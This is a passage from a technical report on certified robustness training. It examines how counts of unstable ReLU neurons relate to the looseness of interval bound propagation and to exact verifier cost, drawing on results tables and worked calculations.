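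| Warm-up penalties | Verified error, 70 epochs | Verified error, 160 epochs | Standard error, 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.60% | 67.63% | 54.59% |
| Tightness only | 68.96% | 66.74% | 53.08% |
| Balance only | 69.38% | 66.46% | 53.29% |
| Both | 68.81% | 65.58% | 51.72% |

In the long runs, the balancing penalty alone lowered the verified error by 1.17 percentage points. In the short runs, the difference was only 0.22 points, less than the standard deviation between runs. The penalties also reduced the error on unperturbed images, which is consistent with Shi and colleagues' argument that too many dead neurons reduce what a network can represent.

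When Shi and colleagues trained the same network with two warm-up lengths, the shorter one worsened the imbalance by leaving more neurons inactive. This fits the gradient argument, since a rapid rise in ε makes more neurons unstable before the network has learned to keep useful ones active. Before 2021, researchers dealt with the problem mainly by using long warm-ups. One version of CROWN-IBP spent 900 of its 2,000 epochs on warm-up, whereas the long schedule of Shi and colleagues spends 80 of 160.

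### An activation that is flat on both sides

Lyu and colleagues found that most neurons were dead (their term for stably inactive) in a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP at ε = 2.2/255. They consider this a reasonable outcome of training for robustness, because a dead neuron blocks input perturbations. But a dead neuron also blocks gradients, and a layer whose outputs are mostly zero can represent less.

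A ReLU neuron can block all perturbations only by outputting zero. Lyu and colleagues proposed the parameterized ramp function, or ParamRamp, which gives neurons a second way to block them. It rises like a ReLU between zero and a bending point r, then becomes flat or nearly flat. Training adjusts r separately for each neuron. For negative inputs, the function is either flat or has a small slope, as in the leaky ReLU. The small slope lets some gradient through when a neuron is off.

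If both outer parts are flat, ParamRamp equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − r), which limits x to the range from 0 to r. It therefore has the upper clip that Baader and colleagues had to build from extra ReLUs. With r = 1.5, a neuron with the interval [2, 5] always outputs 1.5. It adds 3 to the certified margin if v = 2 and subtracts 3 if v = −2, whereas a ReLU neuron with the same interval would add 4 or subtract 10 (own calculation).

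These are the verified errors on CIFAR-10 for networks trained and verified with IBP:

| Activation | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 55.19% | 70.81% |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.01 | 52.02% | 69.05% |
| ParamRamp, slope 0 | 53.09% | 68.89% |
| ParamRamp, slope 0.01 | 48.39% | 68.26% |
| ParamRamp, slope falling from 0.01 to 0 | 47.84% | 67.26% |

At ε = 2/255, the leak alone lowers the error by about 3 points, the bend alone by about 2, and both together by about 7. The ReLU figures come from earlier papers, so small differences in training could explain part of the gap. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, the best ParamRamp variant reduced the verified error from 14.80 to 10.90 percent, and an epoch of IBP training took about 9 percent longer.

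In the ParamRamp network, many neurons still ended up on the left flat part of the activation function, but a considerable number were on the right flat part. Lyu and colleagues also compared the network with larger ReLU networks, none of which reached a lower verified error than it did under IBP training. This suggests that the shape of the function matters more than the extra parameters.

Shi and colleagues then got similar results with ordinary ReLUs. Their complete method reached 65.58 percent at ε = 8/255 after 160 epochs, compared with 67.26 percent for IBP with ParamRamp after 3,200. They used a different network, with batch normalization after every layer, so the figures are not a direct comparison of the activations. The results still show that a network can overcome much of the dead-neuron problem while keeping the ReLU.

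### Why tighter bounds often train worse

The bias towards inactive neurons comes partly from the interval bounds themselves. IBP loses correlations at active neurons, while a linear relaxation is exact at both active and inactive ones. Shi and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP left about 19 percent of neurons active without any balancing penalty, more than their improved IBP method did in the same setting. Adding their initialization and penalties to CROWN-IBP made no significant difference.

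Training with tighter bounds therefore looks like an obvious remedy, but it usually gives worse networks. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same convolutional network on MNIST with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They attribute the differences to two properties of the loss, which the table lists alongside the certified accuracy at ε = 0.3:

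| Relaxation | Certified accuracy | Loss can jump | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 86.8% | No | No |
| hBox | 83.7% | Yes | No |
| CROWN-IBP | 75.4% | Yes | Yes |
| CROWN | 70.2% | Yes | Yes |
| DeepZ | 69.8% | No | Yes |

Of the five relaxations, IBP gives the loosest bounds on an ordinarily trained network. The hBox relaxation uses flat IBP bounds at unstable neurons and is exact at stable ones, so its bounds are never looser than IBP's. With a perfect optimizer, training with hBox would do at least as well as training with IBP, but gradient descent evidently finds worse weights with hBox.

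A jump occurs when a tiny change in the weights abruptly changes the bound. One example shows how this depends on neuron states. Let x lie in [−1, 1], let two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w), and let the output be their difference, which is always zero. For w between −1 and 1, both neurons are unstable, and the lower bound on the output under hBox is −1 − w, which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1, both neurons become stably active, the terms cancel, and the bound jumps to its exact value of 0.

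Below w = 1, the gradient doesn't reflect this jump. A gradient step that raises the lower bound decreases w, which moves both neurons towards the inactive state. IBP's bound has the same slope there but stays at −2 once the neurons are active (own calculation). Exactness at active neurons therefore doesn't help an optimizer that approaches them from the unstable side.

CROWN's loss jumps where |l| equals u because CROWN switches between its two lower lines there. DeepZ has no jumps, but its slope u/(u − l) is a ratio computed from the bounds, and these ratios combine from layer to layer. Jovanović and colleagues measure sensitivity by the highest polynomial degree that can appear in the output bound when the first layer's weights move along a line. This degree is 1 for IBP, but for DeepZ with three affine layers of 100 neurons it could in the worst case reach 60,000 (own calculation from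 their formula). A loss this sensitive can have many local optima and saddle points.

They also trained with deliberately loosened IBP bounds to separate the effect of jumps from that of looseness. One version widened every pre-activation interval by ω on each side. Another widened it by an amount between 0 and ω that jumped as the bounds moved. With ω = 1, the first version gave 80.0 percent certified accuracy. The second was tighter and gave 81.8 percent when jumps were rare, but only 57.0 percent when they were very frequent. At ω = 0.01, the jumps made almost no difference.

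Very loose bounds still reduce certified accuracy. With smooth widening and ω = 5, it fell to 13.4 percent, and several of the jumping versions scored exactly 11.3 percent in all four runs. A network can get about that score on MNIST by labelling every image as a one, so these networks had probably collapsed to a constant output (own interpretation).

Continuity and sensitivity do not fully settle the question. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how much each property contributes, and no modification they tried outperformed IBP. The paradox also has exceptions. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Shi and colleagues cite a verified error of 43.61% for a version of CROWN-IBP that keeps its linear bounds throughout training, compared with 48.75% for plain IBP. At larger radii, CROWN-IBP does better if it gradually switches to pure IBP.

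### Tightness after training and its cost

Stabilizing neurons is only part of what IBP training does to a network. Mao and colleagues measured propagation tightness in a four-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with five methods. Adversarial training and COLT use no IBP bounds. IBP-R, the method of De Palma and colleagues, uses them as a weak regularizer. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, applies IBP to a small part of the region. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers:

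| Method | ε | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
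| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

In the adversarially trained network at ε = 2/255, the IBP box is about 1,000 times as wide as the smallest correct box. In the IBP-trained network, it is about 1.25 times as wide, and at ε = 8/255 it is nearly exact (own calculation). At both radii, networks with tighter boxes have lower standard accuracy.

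Inactive neurons alone can't explain such high tightness. In a random network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, only 50 of them active, the tightness is about 0.18 (own calculation). For it to get close to 1, the weights must also nearly meet the sign condition for exact IBP bounds, so that paths through the active neurons hardly cancel. IBP training favors such weights because it reduces the sums of absolute values that determine the IBP width, while correct classification still requires the signed sums to vary with the input.

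Mao and colleagues prove that, in networks without ReLUs, a small step which reduces the extra loss due to ε does not reduce tightness. Their main condition is, roughly, that the IBP width is more sensitive to changes in the weights than the true width is.

Such strict sign constraints also explain the loss of accuracy. Mao and colleagues varied the training radius ε for a three-layer network. IBP training made the network tighter as ε grew, until tightness reached 0.98, while adversarial training hardly changed tightness. At radii up to 0.005, the constraints reduced both standard and certified accuracy. From 0.01 upwards, certified accuracy was higher because the easier proofs more than made up for the worse classifier.

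Certified accuracy doesn't require high tightness if the verifier is precise enough. At ε = 2/255, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy in the table with a tightness of only 0.033. Its IBP boxes are about 30 times too wide, but branch-and-bound verifiers can still prove robustness for many images. At ε = 8/255, however, the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy.

Extra width can recover a little of the lost accuracy. Doubling the number of neurons per layer in a seven-layer network raised SABR's certified accuracy at ε = 8/255 from 34.12 to 34.95 percent, but lowered plain IBP's from 34.17 to 33.98 percent. Extra depth helped less, and the share of training images that IBP could certify at ε = 2/255 peaked at seven layers.

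### Training on smaller boxes

SABR puts less pressure on neuron states than ordinary IBP training because it propagates a smaller box. For each training image, an attack first finds a high-loss point in the perturbation region. SABR then places a box of radius λε around that point, inside the region, and computes the IBP loss on it. This is ordinary IBP training when λ = 1 and adversarial training when λ = 0.

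A smaller box can change a neuron's state and therefore its gradient. Suppose a first-layer neuron has centre 1 and radius 2 on the full region, so its interval is [−1, 3] and it is unstable. With λ = 0.4 and the same centre, the interval shrinks to [0.2, 1.8] and the neuron is stably active. If it fed the logits directly with v = 2, its contribution to the margin would rise from 0 to 0.4, and gradient descent could now raise its lower bound further (own calculation).

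SABR can also multiply the interval bounds by a constant below 1 before each ReLU, as Kaulen and colleagues describe. This makes the box grow more slowly with depth and brings the loss closer to the adversarial loss.

The loss on the small box is no longer an upper bound on the worst loss over the full region, because the worst point may lie outside the box. The final certificates are still valid, since a separate verifier checks the whole region after training. But IBP's bounds may be too loose to certify the network, so SABR depends on a more precise verifier.

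Mao and colleagues varied λ on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. As they reduced it from 1, tightness fell sharply and both standard and certified accuracy rose until λ reached 0.4, where tightness was below 0.5. Plain IBP training at this ε thus makes networks tighter than necessary for a good verifier, at the expense of accuracy. The researchers also found that tightness depends mostly on the radius of the propagated box, λε, and much less on ε itself.

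A related method, MTL-IBP, keeps the full box but trains on a weighted average of the IBP and adversarial losses. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues automatically tuned certified training methods and compared them across the full range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. SABR generally did best where standard accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certified accuracy. They also found that earlier papers had often tuned their methods poorly, and that recent progress was much smaller than those papers had claimed, especially at larger radii.

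Current methods still regularize neuron balance. Kaulen and colleagues write that all state-of-the-art methods use the warm-up regularization of Shi and colleagues, and they tune its weight along with other settings. Mao and colleagues put the share of unstable neurons at about 1 percent for the networks and radii usual in the literature, based on measurements that Müller and colleagues made in 2022.

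## What counts of neuron states predict about looseness

The number of unstable neurons is a poor guide to how loose IBP intervals are, whether "loose" means wide or wide compared with the true output range. It does matter for the bounds and running time of other verifiers that branch on neurons. The count is convenient because it takes a single IBP pass, while computing the true range to measure looseness usually takes too much computation.

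### Width after a ReLU layer

A simple model shows how much width a layer passes at a given share of unstable neurons (own calculation throughout). Suppose that the centres of the pre-activation intervals follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and that all the intervals have the same radius r. A ReLU keeps the part of each interval above zero. The point c + t in an interval with centre c lies above zero with probability Φ((m + t)/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Adding up these probabilities along the interval gives the expected width after the ReLU:

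∫ Φ((m + t)/s) dt, for t from −r to r.

Dividing by 2r gives the width ratio. For r = s/2, the results are:

| Mean centre | Active | Inactive | Unstable | Width ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = −s | 7% | 69% | 24% | 0.17 |
| m = 0 | 31% | 31% | 38% | 0.50 |
| m = +s | 69% | 7% | 24% | 0.83 |

A layer with 24 percent of its neurons unstable may pass a sixth of its width, as at m = −s, or five sixths, as at m = +s. Most of the difference comes from the active neurons, which contribute 0.07 to the ratio at m = −s and 0.69 at m = +s. The unstable neurons also pass more of their own width at m = +s (58 percent, compared with 42 percent at m = −s), because their upper bounds u tend to be larger when the centres are higher.

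The unstable share can also change a lot while the width ratio changes much less. At m = −s, raising the radius from s/10 to 2s increases the unstable share from 5 to 84 percent, but the width ratio only from 0.16 to 0.27. The halving result for random networks is the case m = 0, where the ratio is one half at every radius because Φ(t/s) and Φ(−t/s) add up to 1.

Without assuming a normal distribution, we can still bound the ratio if all the intervals are equally wide. Active neurons pass their full width and unstable ones pass part of it, so the ratio lies between the active share and the sum of the active and unstable shares. Among the IBP-trained networks of Shi and colleagues, the one with the fewest active neurons had 7.4 percent active and 2.1 percent unstable, so with equally wide intervals it would pass between 7.4 and 9.5 percent of the width. The one with the most active neurons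 had 21.3 percent active and 2.8 percent unstable, so it would pass between 21.3 and 24.1 percent. The ratio therefore depends almost entirely on the active share, and the unstable share only sets the gap between the bounds.

In a real layer the radii vary. A neuron with large incoming weights tends to have both a wide interval and a centre far from zero, so neurons that count equally may pass very different amounts of width. A layer with one active neuron at [2, 12] and one inactive neuron at [−2, −1] is half active but passes 10/11 of its total width. To estimate the ratio from the shares, we would have to weight each neuron by the width of its interval.

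The unstable share measures the radius relative to the spread of the centres. At m = 0 it equals 2Φ(r/s) − 1, so a share of 38 percent means the radius is half the standard deviation, and 95 percent means it is about twice. Above that, the share hardly changes. It is 99.7 percent at r = 3s and practically 100 percent at r = 30s, where the intervals are ten times as wide.

The count also doesn't measure any widening after the last ReLU. If we multiply the output layer's weights by 10, every output interval becomes 10 times as wide and no hidden neuron changes state.

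### Looseness relative to the true range

Relative looseness depends on how much the paths through a network cancel, and IBP misses that cancellation whether or not the neurons on those paths are stable. Let x lie in [−1, 1], let two hidden neurons both compute ReLU(x + b), and let the output be the first plus k times the second (own calculation):

| b | k | Unstable neurons | True range | IBP bounds | Tightness |
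|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | [2, 6] | [2, 6] | 1 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0 | [0.1, 0.3] | [−1.7, 2.1] | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | 1 |
| 0 | −0.9 | 2 | [0, 0.1] | [−0.9, 1] | 0.05 |

The bias b determines whether the neurons are stable. The tightness of the bounds is |1 + k|/(1 + |k|) in all four cases, so it depends only on the weight k.

The case of k = 1 extends to networks of any size. If no weight is negative, raising an input never lowers any neuron's value. Every neuron then reaches its minimum when all inputs are at their lower bounds, and its maximum when all are at their upper bounds. IBP computes these two values, so it is exact even if every neuron is unstable (own calculation).

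At the other extreme, IBP can be very loose in a network without any ReLUs. Mao and colleagues study a linear network that compresses d inputs into k numbers and then reconstructs the inputs from them. If the data have only k dimensions, a suitable network of this kind reconstructs every data point perfectly. But for a randomly oriented compression with d much larger than k, the IBP radius grows to about 2k/π times the input radius, while the radius of the smallest correct box grows only in proportion to √k. With k = 100, these radii are about 64 and 8 times the input radius, so IBP is eight times too wide even though the network has no ReLU states to count (own calculation from their formulas).

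IBP bounds on trained networks can be far looser than that. The IBP box of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 1,000 times too wide. Cancelling paths account for all of this excess width, because local tightness involves no unstable neurons.

Across training methods, low counts of unstable neurons and tight bounds tend to go together, but IBP training causes both. If we stabilized neurons another way, such as by adding large biases to switch them all on, the cancellation would remain and IBP would still not account for it.

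### Checking tightness against exact solutions

The tightness figures of Mao and colleagues are for a tiny box, but certification uses boxes of radius ε. To test whether the figures hold for larger boxes, they computed the true tightness at various radii with mixed-integer linear programming, which is exact but slow. They used a small three-layer convolutional network on MNIST, trained either adversarially or with IBP at ε = 0.05. For radii up to 0.05, the mean relative error of the tiny-box figures was at most 0.5 percent. At ε = 0.1, it was 2.2 percent.

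They repeated the check on CIFAR-10 with networks trained at ε = 0.005. The error stayed below 0.3 percent for the adversarially trained network, while the local figure for the IBP-trained one was consistently about 1.2 percent too high. They also report that the error stays low even at ε = 0.01. This does not confirm the approximation at 8/255 (about 0.031), the larger of the two usual CIFAR-10 radii, although they mistakenly describe 0.01 as larger than 8/255.

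The argument for the local measure is that few neurons are unstable, typically about 1 percent. If almost no neuron can change state within the box, the same set of neurons is active nearly everywhere in it. In this argument, the count predicts whether a measurement on a tiny box also holds for a larger one, not how tight the bounds are.

The justification fails for networks with many unstable neurons, such as ordinarily trained image classifiers and, on all but very small boxes, networks with random weights. It can fail badly even for a small network. In the earlier network ReLU(x + b) + ReLU(−x + b) with b = 0.5, the local tightness is 0 at some inputs and 1 at others, but the tightness over the full interval [−1, 1] is 1/6 (own calculation).

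### What an unstable neuron means to an exact solver

A mixed-integer solver needs a yes-or-no variable for each unstable neuron and none for a stable one. Tsay describes the usual encoding, called the big-M formulation. For a neuron with pre-activation x, bounds [l, u] and output y, it introduces a variable a that is either 0 or 1, with four constraints:

- y ≥ x
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)
- y ≤ ua

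If a = 1, the constraints force y = x, so the neuron is on. If a = 0, they force y = 0 and x ≤ 0, so the neuron is off.

The solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a linear program (LP), which is much easier to solve and provides a bound on the true optimum. If the bound is too loose, the solver branches on one of the variables. For a single neuron, the relaxed constraints are exactly the triangle relaxation (own calculation). The solver might therefore have to branch on as many variables as there are unstable neurons, and the size of each triangle depends on the bounds l and u.

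The looseness of the LP also depends on the weights after the ReLU. Take two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with x in [−1, 1]. At x = 0 both outputs are 0, but the triangle relaxation allows each to be as high as 0.5. If the network adds the outputs, the LP's minimum at x = 0 is 0, which is exact. If the network negates the sum, the minimum is −1, which is too low by 1 (own calculation). The neurons and their states are the same in both cases. When the LP minimizes the network's output, the minimum is on the lower sides of the triangle, which follow the ReLU's graph, for neurons with positive weights, and on the chord for neurons with negative weights.

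A network can have any number of unstable neurons and still be easy to minimize. If all weights after the first layer are non-negative, the network is a convex function of its input, and its minimum can be found by solving an LP, without branching. Tsay mentions earlier work on training such networks to speed up optimization under uncertainty.

The count also determines how much work a bound propagator does. In Luna, as LeCates and Wu describe it, the α-CROWN search creates adjustable slopes only for neurons that IBP labels unstable, with separate slopes for the lower and upper bounds on the output. Falsely unstable neurons add variables to this search just as truly unstable ones do.

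### Training for fewer unstable neurons

If unstable neurons slow down exact verification, a network with fewer of them should be faster to verify. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues tested this by changing how networks were trained. Increasing weight sparsity, the share of weights equal to zero, was enough alone to make some intractable verification problems tractable. Adding a penalty on unstable neurons made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. Their public repository, *Code for Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, combines both with adversarial training by default, on a convolutional MNIST network with three hidden layers.

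For each neuron, the stability penalty is

−tanh(1 + l·u).

The product l·u is negative if the neuron is unstable and positive if both bounds have the same sign. The penalty is close to 1 for [−3, 3], 0 for [−1, 1], and close to −1 for [1, 3] (own calculation).

This penalty works best on neurons that are already close to stability. Its derivative with respect to u is 1 for the interval [−1, 1] and about one millionth for [−3, 3]. For [−10, 10], ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to zero (own calculation). Tsay's alternative, the distance to stability min(−l, u), has a derivative of 1 with respect to the nearer bound however wide the interval is. That derivative becomes zero once the neuron is stable, whereas the tanh penalty's derivative shrinks more gradually. At [0.1, 1], for example, raising the lower bound still reduces the tanh penalty.

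Tsay compared the two penalties on networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons. On one test function, at the largest penalty weight, the tanh penalty left an average of 120.3 of the 125 neurons unstable, while the distance penalty left 35.2. He suggests that the tanh penalty may be less effective because its gradient is weaker. The derivatives above support this if the intervals in his networks are wide. His result is compatible with the speed-ups of Xiao and colleagues, who used small input regions and sparse weights, both of which keep intervals narrow (own interpretation).

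A lower count does not necessarily mean narrower IBP intervals. Suppose an unstable neuron has the interval [−1, 2]. There are several ways to remove it from the count (own calculation):

| What happens to the neuron | Width that IBP passes on |
|---|---|
| It stays unstable at [−1, 2] | 2 |
| Training shifts its interval down to [−3, 0] | 0 |
| Pruning removes the neuron | 0 |
| Training shifts its interval up to [0, 3] | 3 |
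| Grafting replaces its ReLU with the identity | 3 |

Grafting here means replacing a ReLU with a linear function. The neuron then needs no relaxation or branching, but it also loses the clipping, so IBP passes on the full width of the neuron's interval. A linear method represents the neuron exactly in the last four cases, but IBP benefits only from the two that set the neuron's output to zero.

The distance penalty can therefore widen IBP's intervals. It pushes each neuron towards the nearer stable state, which for [−1, 2] is the active one. Training with an IBP loss instead tends to switch neurons off. Both reduce the number of unstable neurons, but they leave very different shares of the stable neurons active, and that share largely determines the width ratio.

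### Networks with the same count

Tsay's experiments separate the effect of the number of unstable neurons from the effect of the LP's looseness. He trains small networks as surrogates, which approximate a complicated function with less computation, and then uses a solver to find the input that minimizes the network's output. The input region is the function's entire domain instead of a small box around one point. Without a penalty, nearly all neurons are unstable in almost all of his networks.

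He tests penalties on four quantities:

- the average width of the IBP pre-activation intervals
- the average distance to stability
- the tanh expression of Xiao and colleagues
- the gap between the network's true output and the lowest output that the LP allows for the same input

The gap penalty requires solving an LP for each sampled training point, which made training roughly 5 to 11 times slower in most of his benchmark runs. He also combines it with the width penalty and compares all of these with ordinary penalties on large weights.

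The following results are for networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons and the two-dimensional Ackley function, a standard test function with many local minima. The LP gap here refers to the whole minimization problem. Search nodes are the subproblems the solver examined within its 1,800-second limit.

| Penalty and its weight | Unstable neurons | LP gap | Search nodes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
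| None | 125.0 | 777.85 | over 2,558,663 | over 1,800 |
| Gap, 0.0001 | 125.0 | 0.02 | 601,896 | 592 |
| Distance, 0.0001 | 101.2 | 12.68 | 357,570 | 492 |
| Width, 0.0001 | 99.3 | 8.54 | 486,829 | 470 |
| Width and gap, 0.0001 | 99.8 | 0.00 | 2,772 | 2.5 |
| Width, 0.001 | 66.5 | 1.78 | 3,712 | 2.5 |

With about 100 unstable neurons, the solver needed 470 seconds for networks trained with the width penalty and 2.5 seconds for those trained with the width and gap penalties. The networks differ mainly in their LP gap. Averaged over Tsay's three two-dimensional test functions, the test error with each of the four penalties at weight 0.0001 was 0.78 to 0.90 times that of the unpenalized networks, so a collapse in accuracy does not explain the difference in solving time.

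A small gap isn't enough to make the solver fast either. The gap penalty alone reduced the gap from 778 to 0.02 without stabilizing any neurons, and the solver still took almost ten minutes. Adding the width penalty stabilized about 25 neurons and cut the time by a factor of more than 200. Tsay concludes that the two penalties complement each other, since the width penalty shrinks the search tree by removing variables and the gap penalty improves the bound at each node.

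Even together, the number of unstable neurons and the gap do not determine the solving time. With a weight of 0.01, the gap penalty left 124.8 neurons unstable and a gap that rounds to zero, much as it did at 0.0001, but the solver finished in 1.7 seconds after 1,834 nodes. The worst case is a poor guide to the actual search, since 125 unstable neurons allow up to 2¹²⁵ combinations of states, or about 4 × 10³⁷.

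Tsay found a similar pattern in a larger application, where the network predicts the distribution of delivery costs for different choices of where to open facilities. The deepest networks had 50 inputs, 50 outputs and 125 hidden neurons. Without a penalty, all 125 hidden neurons were unstable, and solving the planning problem took an average of 702 seconds. With the width penalty at a weight of 0.01, the number of unstable neurons fell to 18.9, the LP gap fell from about 2.5 million to 756, and the average time fell to 0.19 seconds. The predictions also became slightly more accurate. With the gap penalty alone, all 125 neurons stayed unstable, and the average time was between 50 and 239 seconds, depending on the penalty's weight.

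A short solving time can also mean that the network has become inaccurate. Among the facility networks with three hidden layers, a strong penalty on absolute weights gave a solving time of 0.03 seconds with 37 unstable neurons, while the width penalty gave 0.10 seconds with 17.8. But the weight penalty also raised the prediction loss to about ten times that of the unpenalized network, which Tsay attributes to a collapse towards a constant output. At nearly equal accuracy, the width penalty gave a solution five times faster than the weight penalty, with a third as many unstable neurons.

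### How closely counts follow measured gaps

For the five-layer Ackley networks, Tsay lists the number of unstable neurons and the LP gap for 22 combinations of penalty and weight, each averaged over repeated training runs. He does not calculate a correlation, so the figures here are this report's own calculations. Among the 16 combinations that do not use the gap penalty, the rank correlation between the number of unstable neurons and the LP gap is about 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Across all 22, it is about 0.38.

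So the count can be a good guide to looseness among networks trained in similar ways. Penalties that shrink weights or intervals usually reduce both the count and the size of the triangles. The gap penalty is an exception because it reduces the gap without stabilizing neurons. The figure of 0.91 depends on the penalties Tsay chose, and it does not show that removing an unstable neuron closes the gap.

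The count is least useful when nearly all neurons are unstable. Three of the 16 combinations have between 124.5 and 125 unstable neurons, and their gaps are 40, 741 and 778. The count saturates in the same way in the normal model, where the unstable share stays near 100 percent while the radius keeps growing.

None of these figures measures the excess width of IBP. Tsay's gap is for an LP that builds its triangle relaxations from IBP bounds but, unlike IBP, tracks how neurons depend on one another. Mao and colleagues measure how loose IBP is but do not compare this with counts of unstable neurons. Shi and colleagues compare the shares of active and inactive neurons with verified error, which depends on accuracy as well as looseness.

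Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, notes that researchers had proposed many certification methods but had studied their tightness less. Tang analyses IBP-Lin, which computes both interval and linear bounds at each layer and keeps the tighter lower bound and the tighter upper bound. The analysis relates tightness to the weights, the number and sizes of the layers, and the choice of bounding lines, and finds that it can depend heavily on the configuration of the trained network.

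Some of the data needed for a direct test of IBP may already exist. To check their local measure, Mao and colleagues had to compute the true output ranges and the IBP bounds of the same small networks at several radii. The IBP pass also provides the bounds needed to count the unstable neurons at each radius, which would show how closely the count follows IBP's excess width (own interpretation).
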